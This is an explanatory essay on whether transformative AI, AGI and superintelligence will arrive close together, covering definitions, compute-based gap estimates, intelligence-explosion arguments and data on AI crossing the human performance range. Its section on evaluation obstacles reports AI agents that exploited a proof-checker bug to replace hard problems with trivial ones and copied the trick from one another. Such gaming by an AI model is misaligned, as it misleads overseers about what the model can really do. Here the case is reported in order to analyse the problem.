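# Will transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence arrive at about the same time?

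## What the three milestones are and what "the same time" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many forecasters expect all three within a short span because they think the milestones require similar levels of capability and that reaching one would speed up the others.

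AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability that a laboratory could in principle test for, whereas transformative AI is a level of impact, which can't be established by testing a machine. So the three could arrive "at about the same time" in some senses but not in others.

### An impact milestone and two ability milestones

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is AI that sets off a change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

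- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

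Two of these conditions, the ones about science and jobs, are about what an AI is able to do. An AI that could do half the world's paid work for about what it costs to employ people would meet the jobs condition even if its developer ran it only on its own servers and it had transformed nothing. Karnofsky grants that neither version of the definition implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. He may be right, but that doesn't limit how much later an AI might meet the short one.

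Other descriptions of transformative AI also shift from impact to ability. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, points out that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI uses a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs, as its example. Other writers keep the focus on impact but require less of it. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. The internet arguably meets that definition, although it changed society less than the Industrial Revolution did.

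Definitions of AGI differ on which humans the machine has to match. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sets a much higher bar. Its 2026 charts use "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

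The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence is an intellect whose thinking is far better than that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest", which leaves open how much better. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so at least ten times faster. They place an AI that performs at expert level in every domain between AGI and superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project calls the same system AGI. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every event of the next decade and still report very different gaps between AGI and superintelligence.

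### Which orders are possible

An AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains also matches humans in nearly all of them, so AGI cannot come after superintelligence. The two could arrive on the same day if the first AGI were also superintelligent. The definitions don't fix any other ordering, so transformative AI can come before both, between them or after both.

The case for transformative AI coming first is that AI need not be general to transform the world. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argues that innovation is limited by the number of human minds, which grows only so fast. PASTA would remove that limit, because its owners could copy it and run the copies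 at different speeds. It would not need to be good at anything outside research, and it could be a collection of specialised AIs, with some writing papers, others designing manufacturing processes and "manager" AIs allocating the work. Karnofsky concludes that AI narrower than AGI would be more than enough to have a transformative effect.

How much narrower PASTA is than AGI is debatable. Karnofsky's sketch of how developers might train PASTA includes generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming solutions to a problem. An AI that had those abilities and could also plan experiments and manage other workers would be a good part of the way to AGI. The PASTA example therefore shows that transformative AI could come before AGI, but it is weaker evidence that the wait between them would be long.

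Other examples don't require a machine that can do most human jobs. Convergence Analysis mentions narrow AI that revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity, a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable, and a malicious actor who uses AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

AGI could also come first and change little for a while. Its developer might keep it in-house, or a government might restrict it. It might also cost far more to run than the people it could replace, and so fail Karnofsky's jobs condition, which includes a cost limit. Genewein and colleagues also take seriously Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". On that view, AGI might matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone and spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. If so, AGI would never count as transformative AI.

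Transformative AI would come last of the three if AI in laboratories advanced from AGI to superintelligence faster than firms, hospitals and ministries could reorganise around it. A superintelligence would then exist in an economy that had changed little. The definitions allow this order, and ordinary delays in adoption would be enough to produce it if AI advanced quickly.

### Finer milestones

"AGI" has so many meanings that some forecasters have nearly stopped using the word. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, replaces it with a series of more precise milestones. Most come with a thought experiment in which the AI appears in the present day.

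| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It can do all of a company's AI research and development, so that the company no longer needs human researchers | It passes the Automated Coder test and, on 1% of the computing power, picks and interprets experiments as well as the company's human researchers would if each were as skilled as its best one |
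| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one | It works within the same computing limits |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
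| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional | It could do those same jobs at that level |

The group measures "twice the lead" in standard deviations, which show how far someone is from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. The Superintelligent AI Researcher would then be six standard deviations above the top researcher, or nine above the median, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach. No real population is that large, so the group asks readers to imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

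The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company would choose AI without human engineers over human engineers without AI. Human engineers may still contribute something at that point. The group's previous milestone, the superhuman coder, was harder to reach. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined it as a system that does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. An easier milestone is reached sooner, so the gap from Automated Coder to superintelligence is longer than the gap from superhuman coder, even if the forecaster's expectations haven't changed.

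Only Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence are about general ability. The coder and researcher milestones concern only the AI industry, and the AI Futures Project says its conversion from skill at AI research to general skill is very rough. None of the milestones is transformative AI. Even the 95% test is about what an AI *could* automate, so a forecast built on these milestones gives a direct estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence but only indirect evidence about when AI would transform the world.

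### Built, deployed, felt

Every milestone has up to three dates: the day a developer has a system with the required ability, the day people outside the developer's research staff can use it, and the day its effects on the world reach the required size. Convergence Analysis separates these dates for transformative AI and stresses how uncertain the intervals between them are. The distinction applies equally well to AGI and superintelligence.

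There is already a gap between building a model and deploying it. By the AI Futures Project's dates, Anthropic was using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the model's public date of 7 April. If AI progress became very fast, a company could build something much better even in six weeks, and the models available to the public would always be out of date.

Scarce computing power can also separate the dates, and the test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI allows for this. The AI does not have to perform 95% of remote jobs all at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies. It has to be able to take over any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. A system could therefore pass as soon as it is finished, even if for years there are too few chips for it to do most of the work it is capable of.

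Convergence Analysis gives two reasons why the next stage, the wait for AGI to have effects, might be short: people have been adopting new technologies faster and faster, and autonomous AGI agents might have effects without people first adopting them. The second reason depends heavily on the agents' goals and the resources they can get.

Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, even though most of it came later. Developments in AI might similarly "lock in" a transformation long before anyone lives through it. Dating transformative AI from the lock-in puts it close to AGI almost by definition, while dating it from the effects may put it decades later.

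It is least confusing to date AGI and superintelligence from when a developer builds them, and transformative AI from when its effects arrive. Most published forecasts of AGI and superintelligence are for when a developer will build them, and some depend on a further assumption. For example, the AI Futures Project said in 2026 that its dates assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The forecast gap between milestones is shorter under that assumption than when intervention is allowed for.

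### Distance in compute and distance in years

The gap between two milestones is usually an amount of calendar time. It can also be a difference in capability, which is commonly measured in effective compute.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Genewein and colleagues give the standard example: training a model to match AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning famous in 2012, has needed about three times less computation with each passing year. For a developer this is as good as having more chips. Effective compute puts the two together:

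effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

If a company uses four times as much training compute as last year and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Cotra converted algorithmic progress into extra training compute this way in her 2020 forecast, and later models use the same method. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. They get 11.25, which they round down to ten. Their figure is for the world's total stock of computing power, not a single training run, and they warn that the true rate could be well above or below it.

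Effective compute lets us state the gap between two milestones without giving dates. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In a shorter account with the same title, he guessed that training AGI would take 10,000 times more effective compute than training the 20% system.

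A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold steps. At one tenfold step a year, the crossing takes four years. If progress runs at eight times that rate, which means eight tenfold steps a year, the same crossing takes six months. (Eight times the rate is not an eightyfold increase per year. It is ten multiplied by itself eight times, or a hundred millionfold.) The capability gap is identical in both cases, and only the speed of travel differs. In general:

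years = number of tenfold steps in the gap ÷ tenfold steps per year

People who disagree about whether the milestones will come close together sometimes disagree about the distance between them and sometimes about the speed of progress. A sceptic may think that superintelligence is enormously far beyond AGI and still expect it within a year of AGI, if AGI makes research fast enough. The speed can also change along the way. Suppose the first of four tenfold steps takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps then take a year, six months, three months and six weeks, a little under two years in all.

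Effective compute is a convenient but not very solid measure. It doesn't show how much ability each tenfold increase adds, so the step from AGI to superintelligence might take two such increases or ten. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of task that an AI completes half the time, and assumes only that this length is a smooth function of effective compute. The AI Futures Project points out that "the same performance with fewer operations" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of performance. The group adds that it looks increasingly doubtful that training compute, as a single number, determines a model's ability. Its website now shows a benchmark-based index by default instead.

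### Feedback loops and Good's argument

A feedback loop, a process whose output becomes one of its own inputs, could raise the rate partway across a gap. AI research becomes such a loop once AI does some of the research, because better AI then helps produce better AI.

A feedback loop in AI progress can work by adding more AI systems or by making better ones. Karnofsky's PASTA loop can work just by adding more, since more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. No system has to be smarter than a human scientist, and Karnofsky thinks that AI only as good as humans at making more PASTA could still cause explosive progress. In recursive self-improvement, each AI designs a more capable successor, which is then better at designing the next.

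The second idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good (1962), who imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the cost, one with that of a baby. Spending slightly more would produce "the baby Newton and better". Its makers would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an explosive development in science.

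His better-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces the central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

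Good's argument is sound up to the claim that the machine would be a better designer than any human. But an intelligence explosion also requires that each new machine improve on the last by a worthwhile amount, and that the difficulty of designing and building it grow more slowly than the designers' ability. Good gave no reason to expect either condition to hold, and most of the later dispute is about whether they do.

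Good's 1965 argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, which is already a superintelligence, so it does not show that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence. Forecasters who want that conclusion have to start the self-improvement loop earlier, at a machine that only equals human researchers, which is why the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone matters so much to them. AISafety.info uses the name "seed AI" for a system that may not be AGI at first but can program well enough to begin improving itself all the way to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a weak form of the loop is already running, in which current models produce and select the data that developers use to train the next ones.

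## The argument that the three levels lie close together in capability

A feedback loop would shorten the gap between AGI and superintelligence by speeding up progress. Some writers expect a short gap even at ordinary speed, because they think the distance itself is small. Their argument has three premises:

1. All minds, from mice to machines, have a place on a single scale of ability.
2. The human range, from the least able person to the most able, takes up a small part of that scale.
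3. AI progress does not slow down at human level.

If these claims are true, an AI that enters the human range will soon surpass it. AGI lies within that range if the bar is the median human. The ability to do half the world's paid work, or all of a scientist's job, also lies roughly within it, and either could satisfy Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI. If the range is narrow, all of these are close together in capability, whatever happens in the economy afterwards.

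Superintelligence requires greatly exceeding the best humans, not just passing them, so the argument also has to cover the distance from the top of the human range to superintelligence. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, if equal gains in skill take equal effort, superintelligence is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Superintelligence is then close if the human range is narrow, but very far away if it is wide.

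Not everyone accepts the premise that capability lies on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that Ray Kurzweil's version of the scale ranks narrow AI below people, even though narrow AI does some tasks better than people do. But the other two premises can also be applied to one skill at a time, and most of the evidence is about individual skills.

### The village idiot, Einstein and the chimpanzee

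The best-known case for a narrow human range is a pair of drawings in *My Childhood Role Model*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the site Read the Sequences. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial, since people deal socially only with other people. The second puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues to the right. Nick Bostrom made the same comparison, and the forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* calls the result the Yudkowsky-Bostrom intelligence chart, on which the village idiot is far closer to Einstein than to the chimp.

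The chart illustrates a claim but gives no evidence for it. The usual evidence is that human brains are nearly identical in design. If imperceptible changes lead from the least intelligent brain to the most intelligent, the argument goes, engineers should also need only small changes to take a machine across the same range. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that looks for clues about AI in the history of technology, describes this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) in order to reject it. If the argument were right, AI would cross the human range "in a blink", without spending years as an employable but limited worker.

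Evolution seems to offer further support. Humans are vastly more successful in some ways than other hominids (the great apes and our extinct relatives), yet little evolutionary time separates us from them. If a small biological change near human level produced such a large gain, a small engineering change might do the same. In one version of the argument, the change that mattered was brain size, so developers could expect outsized gains from simply giving an AI more hardware.

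AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds both versions weak. Natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, and by that standard humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. If it had selected for physics or engineering instead, it might have produced creatures with chimp-sized brains that were like us but somewhat worse at these things, and the jump to humans would have looked smaller. As for brain size, if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached AGI, so adding more would not produce a sudden gain.

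AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success more to groups than to individual brains, since language lets one person's discovery spread to everyone. This weakens the hominid argument as evidence about single minds. But it also gives some support to the view that the three levels lie close together, because AIs can share what they learn far more completely than people can.

AI Impacts still regards the question as open. It doubts there will be a discontinuity, meaning a single advance equal to many years of earlier progress, but AGI and superintelligence could be close together without one.

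### Similar brains and different results

Grace's main objection is that the smartest humans may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design. She imagines a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which can barely crawl because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of tinkering would fix one of them. Someone who has just built a first car from scratch and got it to two miles per hour may need two centuries to match the repaired car's speed, because the broken rocket car already contained almost all the design work that the new car still needs. Similarly, an AI that performs as well as a severely impaired person may lack nearly everything that the person's brain has in common with Einstein's. Grace adds that a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI was not about to surpass living humans when it passed "dead-human-level".

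Harmful mutations are also a reason to expect a spread in human ability. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will always differ in ability, and the differences are weak evidence of how hard a better brain would be to design. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) offers this "mutational load" as one way to reconcile what it calls the common-sense force of Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data.

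These objections show that similar brains need not mean a short engineering distance, but they don't show that the distance is long. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that it is, starting with how much people's results differ. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that at many tasks the median practitioner seems much closer to a complete beginner than to the world's best.

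AI Impacts admits that differences in results can come from training or motivation as well as ability. More fundamentally, the gap between milestones depends on the effort needed to build a machine at each level, and a tenfold difference in output might take very little extra effort to engineer. The time AI has taken to cross the human range is more direct evidence.

### How long machines took to cross the range

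AI Impacts researchers estimated when AI reached beginner level and top human level in several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

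The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A program reached about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, in 1957, though the book that gives this figure cites no source for it. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human had reached by 2020. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov doesn't count as the end date, because a player can win a match against someone who is stronger overall.

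The endpoints for the other games are also rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives a safer estimate of at least 33 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could not date the start exactly because Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends with AlphaStar's victory over a strong professional who was not the world's best player. AlphaStar's performance relative to people also depends on how fast the rules let it issue commands.

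Programs crossed the human range unusually quickly on ImageNet, a test of image classification. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two trained annotators had 5.1%. Hardly anyone practises this task, so a talented human might do much better than that annotator, in which case the crossing took longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found slower progress near the top of the range. Programs that diagnose this eye disease took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level.

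All this counts heavily against a range so narrow that AI must cross it almost instantly. But the crossing time also depends on the speed of progress. If chess programs benefited throughout their 49-year crossing from the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware that Genewein and colleagues trace back six decades, the total hardware gain was between eight and nine tenfold steps. Effective compute now grows roughly tenfold a year, so the same gain would take about nine years. The true distance must have been longer, since chess programmers also found better algorithms, but a crossing that took half a century then could take a fraction of that now.

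General-purpose AI is a better guide to AGI than game-playing programs, and it seems to be crossing the human range in years. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* places the 2024 models o1 and Claude 3.5 at average human level across a broad range of tasks. If that's right, AI has been inside the human range for about two years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, but can now complete some that take hours or days. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. AI has not gone from average to superhuman immediately, but it is advancing much faster than chess programs did.

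### Whether progress slows at human level

Progress in computer chess did not slow when programs reached the level of the best human player. The best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the top machine rating reached 3558.

The same figures show why steady progress might not make the gap to superintelligence short. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as a professional-level chess rating, and the highest human rating is 2882, a lead of 682 points. By 2020, fourteen years after machines passed humans, the best machine led the best human by about as much, 676 points. The AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence is a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over a professional. At 47 points a year, machines would take 29 years to get there from the level of the best human. This comparison is loose, because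 the group counts in standard deviations rather than Elo points. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon after AGI usually needs progress to speed up as well. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which is intelligence spent on getting more intelligence, as the key issue.

Chess may also be a poor guide to general ability, because the result of a game shows which player is better no matter how strong both are, and many other skills have no such test. Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow AI progress between AGI and superintelligence, and some of them would apply particularly at around human level.

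One possible obstacle to progress is the supply of data. Developers train models largely on what people have written, and one estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. Developers might instead let a model use extra computation to improve its answers, then train the next model on the improved ones. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues think a data shortage may slow progress without stopping it.

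Another possible obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. In their view, AI's achievements so far, including new proofs, mostly explore concepts that people supplied. If the barrier is real, AI could improve very quickly up to the edge of human knowledge and then advance only as fast as experiments allow. The barrier is a hypothesis, though, and since 2026 the edge of human knowledge has included mathematics that AI discovered, such as a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

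Evaluation may be harder to fix. Once a model is better than any expert, developers can't check its work against an expert's, and strong AIs are good at finding flaws in automatic tests. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating but had no power to stop it. An AI company whose tests have flaws like this could spend months making its models better only at passing those tests.

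The remaining obstacles could appear at any level of ability:

- **Resources:** spending, chip production and energy supply may not keep growing fast enough, although income from AI could pay for more of each.
- **The current method:** large neural networks may never reach AGI, let alone superintelligence. Researchers may be able to extend the method, or replace it with help from AI.
- **Harder research:** keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But a company that has automated its research could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.
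- **Deliberate slowdown:** accidents or public opposition could lead governments to cap progress, though competition between countries pushes the other way.

Genewein and colleagues do not predict how much any of these will matter, but they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs as well as individual ones.

### Many copies at high speed

A separate argument for closeness would work even if the human range were wide. Because an AGI is software, its owner can copy it with its memories intact, pause and restart the copies, and use more computing power to make them think faster. Copies with the same design can also pool what they learn by sharing the changes that training makes to each of them. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones. They find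 it hard to deny that such a group would be superintelligent, even if no member were a genius. *Keep the Future Human* describes a similar group as the bare minimum for superintelligence, but its AGIs are each better than the top human experts and run at 100 times human speed.

How many copies could a developer run? Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier company's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level at AI research. They count in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write:

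researcher equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

OpenAI's computing power for running models is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a day's work. Dividing the daily total by this average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

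The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It might cost far more if it had to be much larger or think for much longer. A hundredfold increase would cut the central estimate to 200,000, which is still a vast research staff. The estimate also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers. Finally, it assumes that an expert-level AI would need as many tokens for a day-long task as present models use, although present models often fail at such tasks.

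Even so, the numbers are large enough to matter for the definition of superintelligence. If the human team in Genewein and colleagues' definition has 30,000 experts, it would do 300,000 years of work over its ten years. To do that work ten times as fast, an AI would need to match 300,000 experts working for one year. The low end of Chan and colleagues' range is more than six times that. If hours of expert work were all that counted, a single company could go from expert-level AI to superintelligence by running enough copies.

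Research progress depends on how able researchers are and how well they work together, as well as on the total hours they work. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, and that extra researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for results they need. Human organisations also gain from having people with different skills. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether groups of near-identical AIs can gain in the same way, since today's AI teams often benefit from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They expect the answer to depend on the task. A million copies of a median human could run many offices and still never find a difficult proof. The argument is therefore much stronger if "AGI" means an AI as good as top experts than if it means one as good as the median human.

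AI Impacts has a different reply, which is that new products rarely cause sudden jumps, even though almost every product, especially software, takes much less work to reproduce than to design. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, millions of copies of a slightly weaker AI will probably already be running when AGI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that there will be a sudden jump on the day someone builds AGI, but not to expect a long wait for superintelligence, because a large population of nearly general AIs might already do some of the things that only a superintelligence was supposed to do.

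Genewein and colleagues treat groups of AGIs as one of four pathways to superintelligence. The other three are scaling up models and data further, discovering a fundamentally different kind of AI, and having AI improve itself. The pathways can run at the same time, and progress on one may help the others. Only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to extrapolate. The others could make the gap between AGI and superintelligence shorter than past trends imply, but nobody can yet say by how much.

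Cheap copies could also make the milestones arrive further apart. Suppose AI stopped becoming more capable but the computing cost of a fixed task kept falling fourfold each year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization": the intellectual work that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity. It might change the world enough to count as transformative AI, even without AGI or superintelligence.

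### A reference point that moves

People who argue that the three levels are close together in capability often claim that these levels are closer to each other than to current systems. Whether this is true depends on the date, because current systems keep improving.

If AGI is nine tenfold increases in effective compute beyond today's AI, and superintelligence is three beyond AGI, then AGI is closer to superintelligence than to today's AI. After seven of those increases, AGI is only two beyond the AI of that time, so it is no longer closer to superintelligence, even though the two milestones are still three apart. If there is any distance between AGI and superintelligence, this change must happen before AGI arrives, because the distance from current systems to AGI shrinks to zero.

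The time between AGI and superintelligence can be short. If progress has reached six steps a year by the time AGI arrives, the last three steps to superintelligence take six months. But the two levels can also be close together compared with their distance from today and still arrive many years apart. If AGI is thirty steps away and superintelligence is ten steps beyond it, a steady half-step a year would put twenty years between them.

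AI capabilities have advanced a long way in recent years. Chan and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. When AI was far from every milestone, uncertainty about when AGI would arrive could easily exceed the whole gap between AGI and superintelligence, so treating them as one event did little harm. Now that AGI is closer, that gap may be a large part of the time left until superintelligence, so forecasters have to estimate it directly.

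The human standard also rises over time, because better tools, including AI, make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Their definition therefore gives the human experts only the technology of 2010. They also consider a stricter test, which an AI passes if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. If people working with an AI can do much better than the AI alone, an AI could beat every unaided expert years before it passed that test.

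## Whether general ability arrives all at once or skill by skill

An AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks but falls well short at several important ones is not yet AGI. This distinction would matter little if all skills reached human level at about the same time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks forecasters often assume they will, but that progress so far has been uneven. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord points out that AI can prove new mathematical results at expert level but can't run a café at a profit. He had expected any AI that could do the first to be able to do the second.

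Some people once wrongly called chess "AI-complete", meaning so hard that a machine able to master it could do everything else too. Programs mastered chess, and later Go, while still unable to speak English fluently. People then thought fluent language might be the last major obstacle, but today's models have it and still lack other abilities. Ord sees the same pattern in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to track progress. Forecasters can often predict when AI will get nearly everything right on the current benchmark, but not how many more benchmarks will follow before AGI. Ord used to think there would be about one more, but now wonders whether there could be ten.

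### Why some skills come first

Ord's main explanation is the way developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model tries a problem repeatedly, a program checks each answer, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Ord says that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, models' scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from a couple of per cent to nearly full marks.

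Most work offers no such check. No program can mark a history essay or a business strategy right or wrong. Real-world results sometimes show whether the work was good, but slowly and at great expense. A café's accounts show whether it makes money, but Ord thinks an AI learning this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. He can see how AI would become superhuman at skills with checkable answers, but he thinks nobody has much of a theory of how it would do so at other skills.

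Developers have some ways around the problem. Habits that a model picks up in mathematics, such as stopping to check a step, carry over to other subjects, though Ord isn't sure that much else does. Developers can also have a second model grade the first one's work, which helps when the work is easier to judge than to do, as with writing a novel. But the first model then learns to avoid only the faults that the second can detect. Ord suspects that answers to open-ended questions may be getting vaguer, and so harder to prove wrong, rather than more accurate.

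Wiblin is more hopeful. He suggests that AI companies could pay people to read and grade large amounts of work on skills like long-term planning, which, by some estimates he has seen, would only double the cost of a training run. He also thinks that superhuman skill at well-specified tasks might raise skill at messier ones to about human level. Ord agrees that both could happen. If they did, AI's weakest skills would be good enough for AGI but not for superintelligence.

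### What AI can and can't do in mathematics

Mathematics shows the unevenness most clearly, because AI has advanced much faster in one part of the subject than in the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve hardly any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 AI was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried.

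In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question that mathematicians had tried to answer. The question was how to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős had conjectured that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, and the model found a slightly better one. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

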